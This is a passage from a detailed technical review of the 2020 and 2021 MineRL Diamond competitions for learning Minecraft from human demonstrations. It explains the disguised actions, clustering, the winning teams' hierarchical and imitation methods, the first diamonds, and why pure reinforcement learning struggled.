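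But the disguise was partial. The image was still an ordinary picture of Minecraft, apart from the changed textures, because the organisers wanted teams to work on learning from pixels. The teams also knew which game they were playing, and Guss and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced the design of the entries, such as the decision to use a hierarchy. The rewards weren't disguised either. A reward of 8 still meant a wooden pickaxe, so a program could look up what the player had done just before receiving it.

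### Clustering the players' actions

The encoding represented each action as 64 continuous numbers, which ordinary Q-learning cannot handle. HelloWorld tried DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, but found its performance unsatisfactory. Teams usually grouped the actions that human players had taken, so that the agent could again choose from a short list.

K-means, the standard method for this, begins with K points called centres. It assigns every recorded action to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the actions assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The agent then chooses among the K centres. The objective of K-means is to minimise the total squared distance between the recorded actions and their centres, so common actions influence the centres much more than rare ones.

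A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the encoding had only two numbers and that the recordings held 1,000 frames:

| What the player did | Frames | Encoded as |
|---|---|---|
| Walked, turning slightly left | 500 | (0, 0) |
| Walked, turning slightly right | 400 | (1, 0) |
| Attacked | 99 | (4, 0) |
| Made a crafting table | 1 | (0, 5) |

With three clusters, two kinds of action have to share a centre. Merging the two kinds of walking would give a total squared distance of about 222. Merging the crafting frame with the left-turning walk gives only about 25, so K-means does that instead. The shared centre lies at (0, 0.01), which is practically the code for walking left. The agent can then walk in two slightly different ways but cannot make a crafting table, however long it trains. A fourth cluster would solve the problem in this example, but in the real recordings individual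 crafting actions are about ten times rarer, and there are many small variations in camera movement to take up the extra clusters.

According to Guss and colleagues, the team NoActionWasted settled on 150 clusters because some rare but important actions were missing when it used fewer. Another team, michal_opanowicz, used 120. The problem also affected actions other than crafting. In the forum post *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis*, the participant karolisram (2021) reports that agents sometimes had no action for looking up.

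Other teams tried to preserve the rare actions directly. HelloWorld separated the actions that changed the inventory from those that did not, then made 30 clusters of each. The team did not need to know what the encoded numbers meant, only whether any of them had changed. MajiManji compiled a separate list of "necessary" actions, which players took only a few times but in most episodes, and had its agent occasionally try one at random.

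Guss and colleagues present clustering as a technique that emerged because the disguise had ruled out hand-made actions. At least four of the top nine teams in Round 1 used it. But the organisers had also helped spread it. All four example programs they gave participants clustered the actions with K-means, and a tutorial in the MineRL documentation, *K-means exploration*, explained how.

### The results and the correction

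The contest had a main division and an imitation-only track. Teams in the main division could use the recordings and eight million frames of play, while agents in the imitation-only track could not play during training. The table combines both divisions. Scores are averages over 200 episodes, twice as many as in 2019.

| Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Published place | Corrected place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
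| cit-ec.de | 6.40 | 72.51 | 1 | Disqualified |
| HelloWorld | 19.84 | 39.55 | 2 | 1 |
| michal_opanowicz | 9.29 | 13.29 | 3 | 2 |
| NoActionWasted | 16.48 | 12.79 | 4 | 3 |
| Rabbits | Not in the published top nine | 5.16 | 5 | 4 |
| MajiManji | Not in the published top nine | 2.49 | 6 | 5 |
| BeepBoop | 3.11 | 1.97 | 7 | 6 |

The correction appears in a footnote to the organisers' report on the 2021 contest, where Kanervisto and colleagues state that the original first-placed team, which scored above 70, was retroactively disqualified for breaking the rules. They do not name the team, but only cit-ec.de scored that high, and their table lists HelloWorld's 39.55 as the best result of 2020. HelloWorld also claims first place in its paper, and *JueWu-MC* (2021), which describes the 2021 winning agent, names HelloWorld's system as the 2020 winner.

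The footnote does not specify which rule cit-ec.de broke. The published description of the team's method covers a network that learned to pick out tree trunks in the image using reward estimates, without labels, but includes little about how the agent chose its actions. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the team evaded the disguise or broke an unrelated rule. Either way, the score of 72.51 is not evidence of what a legitimate method could achieve.

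The disqualification also affects the averages in the 2020 report. Guss and colleagues give an average of 16.42 for the top nine teams in Round 2, compared with 25.84 in 2019. Only seven teams scored anything, so the 16.42 includes two zeros as well as the disqualified entry, which supplied almost half of the total. Replacing that entry with a third zero lowers the average to 8.36. Scores therefore fell by about two thirds from 2019, rather than by a little over a third as the published figures suggest.

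### HelloWorld's system

HelloWorld divided the task into stages and trained a separate low-level policy for each. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the five policies, which learn in different ways because the team tested several algorithms and kept whichever suited each stage.

| Stage | How the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Chop trees | Soft Q imitation learning, with practice in the game |
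| Make a wooden pickaxe | Behavioural cloning from the inventory alone |
| Dig for stone | Margin loss on the recordings |
| Make a stone pickaxe and furnace | Random choice among clustered crafting actions |
| Search for iron | The digging policy mixed with random actions |

The team designed the two crafting stages so that the rarity of crafting would not matter. For the wooden pickaxe, the team kept only the recorded frames in which the inventory changed and discarded the images. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units was enough to predict the next crafting action from the player's inventory. The stone pickaxe and furnace can be made in either order, so an agent that keeps trying the relevant crafting actions at random will eventually make both.

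HelloWorld trained the digging policy with a loss very similar to DQfD's margin loss, but left out the practice in the game that DQfD also uses. HelloWorld couldn't start the simulator in the middle of a recorded game, with a wooden pickaxe already in hand, so the agent would have had to play through the earlier stages every time it practised this one.

The system also had to decide when to switch from one policy to the next. Switching at each new reward would fail at the first step, because the agent gets that reward for its first log but needs at least three logs to make a wooden pickaxe. The crafting table takes four planks, the pickaxe three and its sticks two, nine in total, and each log yields four planks.

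HelloWorld therefore trained a selector, a network that predicts from the current state which policy should act. To label its training data, the team cut the recordings into five parts, using as thresholds the smallest numbers of logs and stones with which players had gone on to finish the stone pickaxe and furnace. The team used the version of the task that rewards every log and stone, so it could count them from the accumulated reward. The organisers allowed this method because the thresholds came from the recordings.

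### Learning from rewards of one and zero

The tree-chopping policy used soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) designed to correct the drift of behavioural cloning. SQIL runs Q-learning with a reward of 1 for every recorded human step and 0 for every step the agent takes itself, ignoring the game's own rewards. This gives the agent a reason to return to situations that the players reached, an incentive that behavioural cloning doesn't provide.

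The agent starts with the human recordings in its replay buffer, then adds its own experience as it plays. Each training batch is half human and half its own. The values follow a "soft" version of the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r + γ · log Σ exp Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ in the next state s′. The logarithm of the sum is a smoothed maximum: it is close to the highest value when one action is far better than the others, and larger when several are about equally good. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), so it usually takes the better ones but still varies its behaviour.

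An agent can learn from its own steps even though they all earn nothing, because they can lead to states that have value. Suppose that an agent has strayed from a path that a player followed, and that the player's next 20 steps earn 1 each. With γ = 0.99, and with the ordinary maximum to keep the arithmetic simple, that stretch is worth about 18.2. If the agent can get back to it in three steps of its own, the first of those steps is worth 18.2 × 0.99³, or about 17.7. A step that leads away from anything a player did is worth nothing. The agent therefore learns to return to states like those the players visited, even though no recording shows how.

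As the agent gets better at imitation, its own steps resemble the human ones but still earn 0, so the reward for behaving like a player appears to shrink. Drawing half of each batch from the recordings keeps that reward from falling below one half, and Reddy and colleagues found no harm in practice if they stopped training once the loss had settled. Across several games and simulated bodies, SQIL did better than behavioural cloning and about as well as GAIL, a more complicated method that trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's.

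SQIL was also the best of the organisers' example programs, but it scored only 2.94 on the full task. HelloWorld used it only for chopping trees. The policy was trained first on Treechop and then in ObtainDiamond, with recordings that the team had cut off at the first plank. Mao and colleagues describe this cut as crucial, because recordings of digging and crafting misled the agent. They also found that a deep residual network improved performance little, whereas mc_rl's members had obtained large gains from bigger networks with behavioural cloning.

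### Where HelloWorld's agent stopped

HelloWorld's first-round entry had only the first three policies and scored 19.84. Adding the last two raised the score to 39.55. The table compares HelloWorld's final agent, tested over 200 episodes, with the retrained version of the 2019 winner, which Skrynnik and colleagues tested over 1,000 episodes.

| Share of episodes that reached the item | HelloWorld, 2020 | 2019 winner, retrained |
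|---|---|---|
| Log | 64% | 86% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 46% | 71% |
| Stone pickaxe | about 31% | 64% |
| Iron ore | 7% | 10% |
| Iron ingot | 0% | 2% |

More than a third of HelloWorld's episodes ended with no reward. The agent often started in water, in a desert or on a cliff, and did not find a tree. The policies acted one after another, so failures at each stage compounded. Of the 128 episodes in which the agent collected at least one log, 92 reached a wooden pickaxe, 72 reached stone, 63 reached a stone pickaxe or furnace (or both), and only 14 reached iron ore. Mao and colleagues give the wooden-pickaxe policy's success rate as 78.6 per cent, but this appears to leave out the 11 episodes that stopped at one log. Including them lowers the rate to 72 per cent.

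Once the agent had a stone pickaxe, it found iron about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the 2019 winner. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but searching partly at random evidently didn't hurt the agent much. HelloWorld fell behind mostly at earlier stages, in finding wood and making the first tools.

Mao and colleagues call the system fully automatic and independent of the game. "Fully automatic" is a fair description of how it runs, since the program found its own actions and thresholds in the encoded recordings. Its independence from the game is harder to accept, because people chose the five stages, decided that the image was irrelevant to crafting, and knew that the stone pickaxe and furnace could come in either order. Mao and colleagues attribute the division into subtasks to "human priors". Because the actions were disguised,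 programmers could not write a crafting script, but they could still design a system around what they knew about Minecraft.

### Imitation without any practice

The organisers added the imitation-only track partly because earlier participants had asked for it and partly to measure how much a method could achieve from recordings alone. The track also required less computing, because entrants did not have to run the simulator for training. After the correction, the track's two best entries placed second and third in the whole competition. The only entry above them was HelloWorld, which used practice in the simulator only to train its tree-chopping policy.

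The track's winning entry, by michal_opanowicz, used behavioural cloning with 120 clusters. The team took the image network from the 2019 team mc_rl and added an LSTM, a layer that carries a memory from one frame to the next. They trained the LSTM on sequences of 100 steps, carrying the memory over from each sequence to the next. When playing, the agent sampled from the predicted probabilities. In most episodes it got only as far as sticks or a crafting table.

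NoActionWasted, whose members had worked on i4DS's entry in 2019, also combined a residual network with an LSTM. The team trained only on successful games, which consistently helped. Its network predicted both each action and how many frames to hold it. This helps with long actions such as breaking a log, and it means the agent makes fewer decisions per episode. A network trained directly on the 64 numbers, without clustering, had failed.

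Guss and colleagues add that NoActionWasted fine-tuned its network by reinforcement learning, using the same experience replay, advantage clipping and CLEAR as i4DS the year before. The imitation-only track forbade such fine-tuning, so it was presumably part of a separate experiment. Only half a point separated the two entries in the final, and NoActionWasted was well ahead in Round 1, so their final order is weak evidence of which was better.

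Kanervisto and colleagues explain that the organisers dropped the track in 2021, after only one year, because participants tended to combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

### How much the disguise cost

Scores clearly fell, but it is hard to say how much the encoding contributed, because the organisers' report does not test the same method with and without it. Two comparisons of behavioural cloning between the years come fairly close. In 2019 mc_rl scored 42.41, while in 2020 michal_opanowicz scored 13.29 with the same kind of image network, a fall of more than two thirds. i4DS's 2019 clone averaged 16.2 before it practised, and NoActionWasted's 2020 clone scored 12.79, a fall of only about a fifth. The teams changed other things as well, so neither figure isolates the effect of the encoding, but together they suggest that it hurt good systems more than mediocre ones. This makes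 sense if the best 2019 entries owed much of their success to carefully chosen actions.

An experiment in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* gives more direct evidence of how valuable such choices were. Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues (2021) trained Q-learning agents on the undisguised task. With a separate agent for each item and extra rewards, the average over five runs was 4.5 points. It rose to 33.5 when they replaced the crafting policies with fixed scripts. The 2019 rules already forbade most scripts of this kind, so the experiment exaggerates what the encoding took away from a team that followed the rules. But it shows how much a little knowledge of crafting can raise the score, and the encoding made that knowledge hard to write down.

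The gap between the winning scores, 61.61 in 2019 and 39.55 for HelloWorld, may understate how much further the 2019 agent got. HelloWorld's agent made a furnace as soon as it had enough stone, while the 2019 winner made one only after finding iron. These early furnaces were worth about 10 of HelloWorld's points.

Other changes also made 2020 harder. The stricter rules introduced with the encoding would have lowered some scores on their own. Guss and colleagues believe that the pandemic reduced the number of submissions, although twice as many teams took part. Kanervisto and colleagues report that 36 of 95 teams scored anything in Round 1, compared with 38 of 47 in 2019. Lack of experience with the encoding probably contributed. In 2021, when teams had had a year to get used to it, the winner of the restricted division scored 76.97 under the same kind of disguise, more than the best agent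 of 2019 scored without it.

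## The 2021 Diamond competition: diamonds only where hand-coding was allowed

In 2021 the organisers divided the contest into two tracks. The research track kept the 2020 rules, while the new intro track allowed any method and any amount of computing. MineRL agents obtained diamonds for the first time that year, but only in the intro track. WinOrGoHome, a team from the games company NetEase, found them there in 21 of 100 episodes. X3, a team from the technology company Tencent, won the research track with 76.97 points, almost twice the best valid score of 2020, but did not obtain a diamond.

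### Why there were two tracks

Kanervisto and colleagues explain that the restrictions had narrowed the pool of entrants to people already skilled in reinforcement learning. Intro-track entrants saw the real actions and inventory, could write behaviour by hand, trained on whatever machines they had, and submitted only the finished agent. They could not modify the game. The organisers hoped some of them would move on to the research track, which offered larger prizes.

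Research-track teams still had eight million frames and four days on one Nvidia K80, a graphics processor from 2014, for training. The organisers again retrained the finalists' programs with a new encoding. According to AIcrowd, frames that an agent skipped by repeating an action also counted towards the eight million. The rules also allowed publicly available pre-trained networks that had not been trained on Minecraft.

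The intro track had looser rules than the research track, as one of its example programs shows. In AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021*, an agent trains on the recordings for less than ten minutes to learn to chop trees. It plays for 2,000 steps, and then a script makes a wooden pickaxe and digs for stone. The research track prohibited both the script and switching to it at a fixed step.

Submissions rose from 490 in 2020 to 1,190 in 2021, but the number of teams fell from 95 to 59, and the number of research entries that scored any points stayed at 36. The intro track evidently led participants to submit more often. There is less evidence that it brought new people into the research track, although six of the intro track's ten best teams also made the top ten in the research track's first round.

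### The research track

| Team | Round 1 | Round 2 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | 68.12 | 76.97 | Seven stages, each with its own policy |
| WinOrGoHome | 10.55 | 22.97 | Behavioural cloning with a recurrent network |
| SneakySquids | 22.54 | 14.35 | Behavioural cloning with a pre-trained language model |
| JBR_HSE | Not in the top ten | 10.33 | Q-learning over cloned options |

Two strong teams from Round 1 are missing from the organisers' final table. PA-P had come second with 54.94 points, and MCAgent fourth with 17.70. X3's paper, *JueWu-MC*, lists MCAgent third in the final with 18.98. Kanervisto and colleagues say they disqualified teams for breaking the rules but don't name them, so the reason for either absence is unknown. X3 may have been less far ahead of the field than its lead over the published runner-up suggests.

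### X3's two levels

X3's agent has a controller and seven low-level policies. To divide the task into stages, the team first treated every item that earns a reward as a separate skill, then looked at how long players took to earn each reward. The team made each skill with a long delay, such as finding iron ore, its own stage, and grouped neighbouring skills with short delays together. For example, planks, sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe form a single stage.

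The controller is a small network that predicts the agent's current stage from its inventory. X3 trained it on the divided recordings, much as HelloWorld had trained its selector in 2020. The conference version of *JueWu-MC* explains that reinforcement learning could in principle have trained the controller, but the limits on training resources made imitation more practical.

The next table gives the method for each stage and the share of agents entering the stage that completed it.

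| Stage | X3's method | X3 | HelloWorld, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop trees | SQIL with action-aware representation | 92% | 64% |
| Wooden pickaxe | Ensemble cloning | 96% | 78.6% |
| Stone | DQfD on recordings only | 96% | 78.3% |
| Stone pickaxe and furnace | Random choice among three actions | 87% | 84.7% |
| Iron ore | PPO with action-aware representation and self-imitation | 46% | 23% |
| Iron pickaxe | Random choice among three actions | 11% | 0% |
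| Diamond | As for iron ore | 0% | 0% |

X3 clustered the players' actions separately for each stage, so the tree-chopping policy could have 64 actions and the wooden-pickaxe policy only five. This also helps keep rare crafting actions from disappearing into clusters of common ones, because an action that is rare over a whole game is much less rare within the stage that needs it.

### Highlighting what an action affects

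X3 used action-aware representation learning to direct the agent's attention to the relevant part of the image. For example, attacking affects the block in front of the player, while turning left changes the edges of the view. The team wanted the network to learn these relationships without labels.

A convolutional network first converts the image s into a grid of features, f(s). For each action a, X3 trains a linear function g to predict the next grid, f(s′), from the current one. The team then freezes g and trains another network to produce a mask m, which gives every cell of the grid a number between 0 and 1. The mask minimises

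L = ‖g((1 − m) · f(s)) − f(s′)‖ − η ‖g(m · f(s)) − f(s′)‖,

where the bars measure the size of the prediction error, the multiplication is cell by cell, and η is 0.1.

The first term is small if g can still predict the next grid after the mask has removed the highlighted cells. The second term lowers the loss if g predicts badly from the highlighted cells alone. Together they train the mask to highlight the cells that make the outcome hard to predict. When the agent attacks a tree, the hills in the background will look the same a moment later, but the block of wood may or may not break, so the mask should highlight the wood.

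The policy then receives (1 + m) · f(s) instead of f(s). A feature of 0.6 becomes 1.2 where the mask is 1 and stays 0.6 where it is 0, so the agent loses no information. In X3's visualisations, the mask for "attack" highlights objects in front of the agent, and the masks for turning highlight the parts of the image that change most. The visualisations show that the mask behaves as intended, but they don't show how much it helps the agent play.

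### Learning from its own successes

Iron ore is hard to find by trial and error, so X3 wanted the agent to learn more from its successes. Self-imitation, the existing method, does this with the same advantage clipping that i4DS used in 2019. X3 objected that clipping wastes much of the agent's limited experience.

The team's alternative, discriminator-based self-imitation, stores successful and failed episodes in two separate buffers. A network called the discriminator learns to tell from a single state s which buffer it came from. Its output D(s) is close to 1 for states typical of success and close to 0 for states typical of failure. Training should maximise the average of log D(s) over the successes plus the average of log(1 − D(s)) over the failures. (The paper prints the second part as 1 − log D(s), apparently by mistake, since that formula would not produce the value of 0.5 that it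 describes for states the network can't tell apart.)

The agent gets an extra reward of +0.01 whenever it reaches a state with D above 0.9, and −0.01 for a state with D below 0.1. If most successful searches passed through caves and most failed ones ended in open water, the extra reward would draw the agent back towards caves even after it had strayed. This is similar to SQIL, except that the agent returns to its own successful episodes rather than to the players' recordings.

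The method can only work once the agent has succeeded at least occasionally. X3 used it for the diamond stage too, but no agent completed that stage, so the discriminator probably had no successful episodes to learn from.

### Agreement among the clones

Players make the same things in different orders. If one makes sticks before the crafting table and another makes the table first, a clone trained on both is given two different actions for nearly the same inventory. X3's consistency filtering removes this conflict. For each recording of a stage, the program lists the actions that changed the player's state, in the order they first occurred. It then keeps only the recordings with the most common list. This works on disguised actions because the program only has to check whether two actions are the same.

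The team randomly divided the remaining recordings into ten parts, trained a clone on each, and had the ten clones vote on every action. A single clone is unreliable in situations its recordings don't cover, but the ten are less likely to all make the same mistake. Each clone has only a tenth of the data, which seems acceptable for a stage with five possible actions.

### How much the techniques explain

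X3 tested its system without each of the three techniques in turn, and every removal made the agent worse. Ensemble cloning and action-aware representation contributed more than self-imitation, which helps only in the late stages that many agents never reach. *JueWu-MC* presents these results as training curves and a ranking, without scores.

Something else must also have contributed to X3's lead over HelloWorld, because X3 was ahead even in the stone stage, where it used none of its three new techniques. Both teams trained only on recordings for that stage, with a similar loss, but X3 succeeded 96 per cent of the time and HelloWorld 78 per cent. Separate action clusters for each stage are one possible reason. Another is that the two sets of percentages may come from different conditions. Multiplying X3's rates together implies that about 34 per cent of episodes found iron ore and 4 per cent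 made an iron pickaxe, for an average score of at least 113 points, but X3's official score was only 76.97. HelloWorld's rates imply about 42 points, close to its official 39.55.

X3's agent scored over 100 on MineRL version 0.3.7 but lower in the official evaluation. X3 attributes the drop to the update to version 0.4.2, which it says hurt many teams. The update may have affected crafting, because Kanervisto and colleagues report that research-track agents' success rates fell sharply at the wooden pickaxe in the official test, whereas X3's own figures show almost no drop there.

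X3 also used less practice than the rules allowed. In the team's own tests, the agent passed the best earlier results under the 2020 rules after half a million frames and reached 100 points after 2.5 million. This is plausible because the controller and four of the seven stages needed no practice. The later stages were harder, and only one in nine agents that found iron ore went on to make the pickaxe. The pickaxe takes three ingots, so an agent that had found only one piece of ore would have failed however well it crafted.

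In the tree-chopping stage, X3 came close to breaking the rules by changing SQIL's constant reward so that it increased as the agent approached states that earn a reward. This resembles the hand-coded reward for approaching trees that the organisers had banned since 2020. The paper doesn't explain how the program measured how close the agent was. It could have learned this from the recordings, for instance from the time left until the player's next log, which would be less objectionable. The organisers checked the finalists' code by hand and accepted the entry.

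### Three other uses of the recordings

WinOrGoHome's research entry never played the game during training. The team took NoActionWasted's recurrent behavioural-cloning agent from 2020, which had scored 12.79, and raised the score to 22.97 with a few changes. They gave the network the current reward as an extra input, which helped it recognise how far the game had progressed. They also gave more weight in training to frames in which the disguised inventory changed a lot. This emphasised crafting, which is rare and therefore hard to learn, without requiring the team to decode anything.

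The network also had to predict the reward still to come in the recording, expressed as log(1 + value)/8. The logarithm keeps large rewards from dominating: a value of 10 becomes 0.30 and a value of 1,000 becomes 0.86. The team also lowered the learning rate gradually during training. It reported no tests of the individual changes, so any one of them could account for most of the improvement.

SneakySquids, from the University of Geneva, fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of a text. The team removed below-average demonstrations, clustered the actions, and trained the model to predict the player's next action from the last ten seconds of play. For each moment, the model received two vectors, one from an image network and one from the disguised inventory. The ten-second memory let the agent move smoothly and craft in short bursts.

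According to Kanervisto and colleagues, the model pre-trained on text learned faster and scored higher than similar models that started from random weights. This benefit in Minecraft is surprising, but the team had seen similar results in other research. The entry's score still fell from 22.54 in Round 1 to 14.35 after retraining, and the team blamed its limited performance on the scarcity of recordings.

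JBR_HSE, from HSE University and JetBrains Research, wanted to use reinforcement learning only for long-term decisions. It cut every recording into the same number of equally long pieces, then trained one clone on all the first pieces, another on all the second pieces, and so on. A DQN chose which clone should act for the next few steps. This did better than imitation alone, but scored only 10.33. The team found that clones trained on longer pieces worked better but left less of the training budget for the DQN. Cutting by time was probably also a weakness, since a fast player may be digging for iron when a slow one is still looking for wood. CDS and X3 instead cut the recordings according to the players' progress.

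### The first diamonds

WinOrGoHome's winning agent in the intro track had almost nothing in common with its clone. It was a single network, without a hierarchy, trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO). This widely used form of reinforcement learning lets the current policy play for a while, then adjusts the probability of each action according to its advantage. To keep any one update from changing the policy too much, it maximises the average of

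min [ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ],

where A is the advantage and ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The clip function holds ρ between the two limits, and ε is often 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well, the objective gives no further credit for raising it above 0.12 in that update.

To simplify the task, the team replaced Minecraft's thousands of possible actions with 20 useful ones, and blocked some of these when its knowledge of the game suggested that they were pointless. Blocking can, for example, prevent the agent from trying to make a furnace until it has enough stone, so that it doesn't spend thousands of attempts learning that this fails. The network's inputs were the last four frames on which it acted, the blocked actions, the number of each item in the inventory, and the number of each collected so far in the episode. The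 team also designed a more detailed reward that guided the agent through the dependencies between items.

WinOrGoHome trained its agent on 625 million samples. The agent looked at only every fourth frame, so these amounted to 2.5 billion frames of the game, or nearly 35,000 hours of play. The research track allowed eight million frames and counted skipped ones, so WinOrGoHome used more than 300 times that limit. Kanervisto and colleagues put MineRL's top speed at 300 steps per second. At that speed, one copy of the game would need 96 days to produce this many frames. Research teams could not have done this in four days even without the cap on frames.

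The best submission scored 645.55, and the team reports that its final model averaged above 560. Both figures are well below the human average of 1,004. The model's average is probably the better guide to how well the agent normally played, because the ranking used each team's highest score. One extra diamond in 100 episodes adds about ten points, and chance alone will often change the number of diamonds by about four.

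### X3's script

X3 came second in the intro track with 442.38 points, using much less learning. Its agent followed a behaviour tree, a handwritten set of conditions and actions that the program checks in a fixed order. For instance, if the agent has wood but no crafting table, it makes a table. The team also wrote compound actions, such as attacking until the inventory changes or time runs out, and clearing all the ore in a nearby vein. Simple rules based on colour helped the agent recognise certain blocks and avoid dying.

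Only tree-chopping was learned, using SQIL. Kanervisto and colleagues explain this choice by noting that a single if-then statement can handle a crafting step, but it is hard to write a program that recognises a tree in an image and walks to it. The organisers saw a similar pattern in the NetHack Challenge, a contest in another complex game, where handwritten programs clearly beat learned ones.

X3 reports that the agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 per cent of runs and obtained a diamond in 10 per cent. These rates would give an average of at least 485 points, so they are probably rounded or come from runs other than the official test. Even allowing for this, the agent made iron pickaxes many times more often than X3's research entry did.

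### Knowledge or computing power

Six teams reached the top ten in both the intro track and Round 1 of the research track. They trained their own agents in both, so the organisers' retraining does not affect the comparison.

| Team | Research track, Round 1 | Intro track |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 10.55 | 645.55 |
| X3 | 68.12 | 442.38 |
| zhongguodui | 11.08 | 349.97 |
| MCAgent | 17.70 | 323.82 |
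| xianyu | 16.71 | 79.06 |
| PA-P | 54.94 | 69.50 |

All six teams did better without the restrictions, but the improvement ranged from about a quarter for PA-P to a factor of 61 for WinOrGoHome. Being free to use any method evidently helped little unless a team put a lot of engineering or computing into it.

Kanervisto and colleagues see the intro-track results as evidence that domain knowledge is effective. X3's two entries support this view. Both used SQIL to chop trees, but the intro entry replaced most of the other learned policies with a script that needed no training. Knowledge of the game therefore probably explains most of X3's improvement, although the intro agent also benefited from an undisguised inventory.

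WinOrGoHome's diamonds are harder to explain, because the team added knowledge and computing power at the same time. Separating their effects would require training the same agent, with its 20 actions and shaped reward, for only eight million frames, and training PPO for 2.5 billion frames with disguised actions and the original reward. The organisers' report includes neither experiment. It also omits the agent's score early in training, which could have partly replaced the first experiment. The two factors may also depend on each other. An agent with a poor list of actions might make very few iron pickaxes to learn from, even over billions of frames, and a good list might be of limited use with only eight million frames of practice.

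Results from later systems suggest that knowledge can replace much of the practice. *RL-GPT* (2024) combines reinforcement learning with program code written by a language model, and reports diamonds in 8 per cent of attempts after three million samples, fewer samples than MineRL allowed. VPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022 on videos of people playing, had far more practice. According to *Interpretability in Action* (2024), it obtains diamonds 20 per cent of the time, about as often as WinOrGoHome's agent, after 70,000 hours of video and over 230,000 hours of play. VPT had to use a keyboard and mouse as a person does, without 20 shortcut actions. But *RL-GPT* used a different simulator, and VPT was trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe, one item beyond the diamond, so neither comparison shows how much each factor contributed in 2021.

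The published description of WinOrGoHome's intro agent doesn't mention the human recordings. If the team used none, the most successful agent in three years of a competition about learning from demonstrations learned without them. It would have relied instead on far more practice than the research track allowed, and on actions and rewards that people had designed for the task.

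## How far reinforcement learning got without demonstrations

Apart from WinOrGoHome, which obtained 21 diamonds, the agents in the Diamond competitions that learned from reward alone rarely got past the first wooden items. Researchers outside the competitions have since trained agents to obtain diamonds in several ways, including one that used no human data, but under conditions that the research track did not allow.

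### The entries that used no recordings

Two of the top nine teams in 2019 did not use the recordings, and they had the two lowest scores of the nine. The team karolisram started from the organisers' example PPO program, shortened its list of actions and let it choose a new action in every frame. The team scored 7.87 points. Elytra started from the organisers' version of Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. It limited the camera to one axis, added a little randomness to the environment, and scored 8.25.

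Milani and colleagues gave karolisram the runner-up research prize for relying purely on reinforcement learning, whereas mc_rl relied purely on imitation. Their count of teams implies that Elytra also used no human data, though they never say so outright. Seven of the nine teams used the recordings, and the descriptions of the seven entries other than karolisram's and Elytra's all mention or imply human data.

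Both averages are below 11 points, the total an agent earns in an episode if it gets as far as a crafting table. An agent could average 7 by collecting a log, planks and sticks every time, or by usually finding nothing and making a stone pickaxe in about one episode in 14, so the averages alone don't show how the agents played. LAIR, the weakest of the seven teams that used recordings, scored 14.73.

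The 2020 competition adds two more cases, both example programs rather than teams' entries. Guss and colleagues report 0.42 points for Rainbow and 0.11 for PDDDQN, a simpler relative of it. Their two example programs that used demonstrations, DQfD and SQIL, scored 2.39 and 2.94. An agent earns at least one point in any episode in which it finds a log, so Rainbow's agent found no wood in at least 58 per cent of its episodes, and PDDDQN's in at least 89 per cent. All four programs chose from a list of clustered actions. If the clusters came from the recordings of human players, as they did for most teams, then even Rainbow and PDDDQN had some human guidance about which actions were worth trying.

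Four agents are weak evidence for a general claim about reinforcement learning, especially since all four were standard programs with few or no changes. Teams that wanted to win had every reason to use the recordings, so most of the engineering went into methods that did. The gap in scores therefore reflects differences in effort as well as the value of demonstrations. Scores also depended heavily on each year's conditions. In 2019, Elytra used no recordings but could read and choose its actions, and it scored almost three times as much as the best example program did in 2020 with recordings and disguised actions.

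The results do support the narrower claim that standard algorithms, used with little modification, averaged less than a crafting table's worth of points in eight million frames. In a small trial in the dataset paper, reinforcement learning without demonstrations likewise did no better than chance at chopping trees.

### Why the diamond was so hard to reach

Looking back over three years of competitions, Kanervisto and colleagues give three reasons why it took so long to obtain diamonds: important events are rare, training limits were strict, and the simulator is slow.

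Their example of a rare event is making a wooden pickaxe. The agent has to make a crafting table, place it, face it and choose the action "craft wooden pickaxe" while holding three planks and two sticks. A programmer can write this sequence in a few lines, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to find it by chance.

Suppose that an agent has turned three logs into 12 planks and now picks at random among four actions: make a table (four planks), make sticks (two planks), put down a table, and make the pickaxe. It stands still, so it always faces any table it has put down, and actions whose requirements aren't met do nothing. The whole job takes nine planks. The three left over are enough for a second batch of sticks, but a second table or a third batch of sticks uses wood needed for the pickaxe. Over all possible orders, the agent has about a 13 per cent chance of making the pickaxe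 before it runs short of wood.

The reward doesn't teach the agent to save wood either. The first table earns 4 points. A second one doesn't change the score, so the agent cannot tell that making it was a mistake until it has made a pickaxe at least once. A real agent also has a worse chance than this one, because most of its actions are steps, turns and attacks, and it may wander off before it tries the right action.

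The limit on frames makes this rarity much more serious. Training lasts eight million frames, or roughly 450 full episodes. If the agent gathers enough wood in a tenth of those episodes and gets one attempt each time, even the generous 13 per cent yields about six pickaxes. Those six are the agent's only direct evidence that making a pickaxe earns reward, and every later item depends on having one.

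The slow simulator also made reinforcement learning hard to tune. At MineRL's top speed, one copy of the game takes about seven and a half hours to produce eight million frames, well within the four days that teams had for training. But reinforcement learning is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and testing 50 combinations three times each would have taken 46 days with one copy. Kanervisto and colleagues point out that Danijar Hafner explored different algorithms in more depth in 2021 by building a Minecraft-like game from scratch. They acknowledge that needing so much tuning partly defeats the purpose of sample efficiency.

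These are explanations after the fact, and the competitions did not test them separately. The best evidence for the first comes from *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games*, in which Kanervisto and colleagues raised their agents' average score more than sevenfold by scripting the crafting. Those agents already earned a reward for every needed item up to the required amount, rather than only the first of each kind, which should make it easier to learn to gather enough wood. Difficulty with crafting had evidently kept their original score well below what their other skills allowed.

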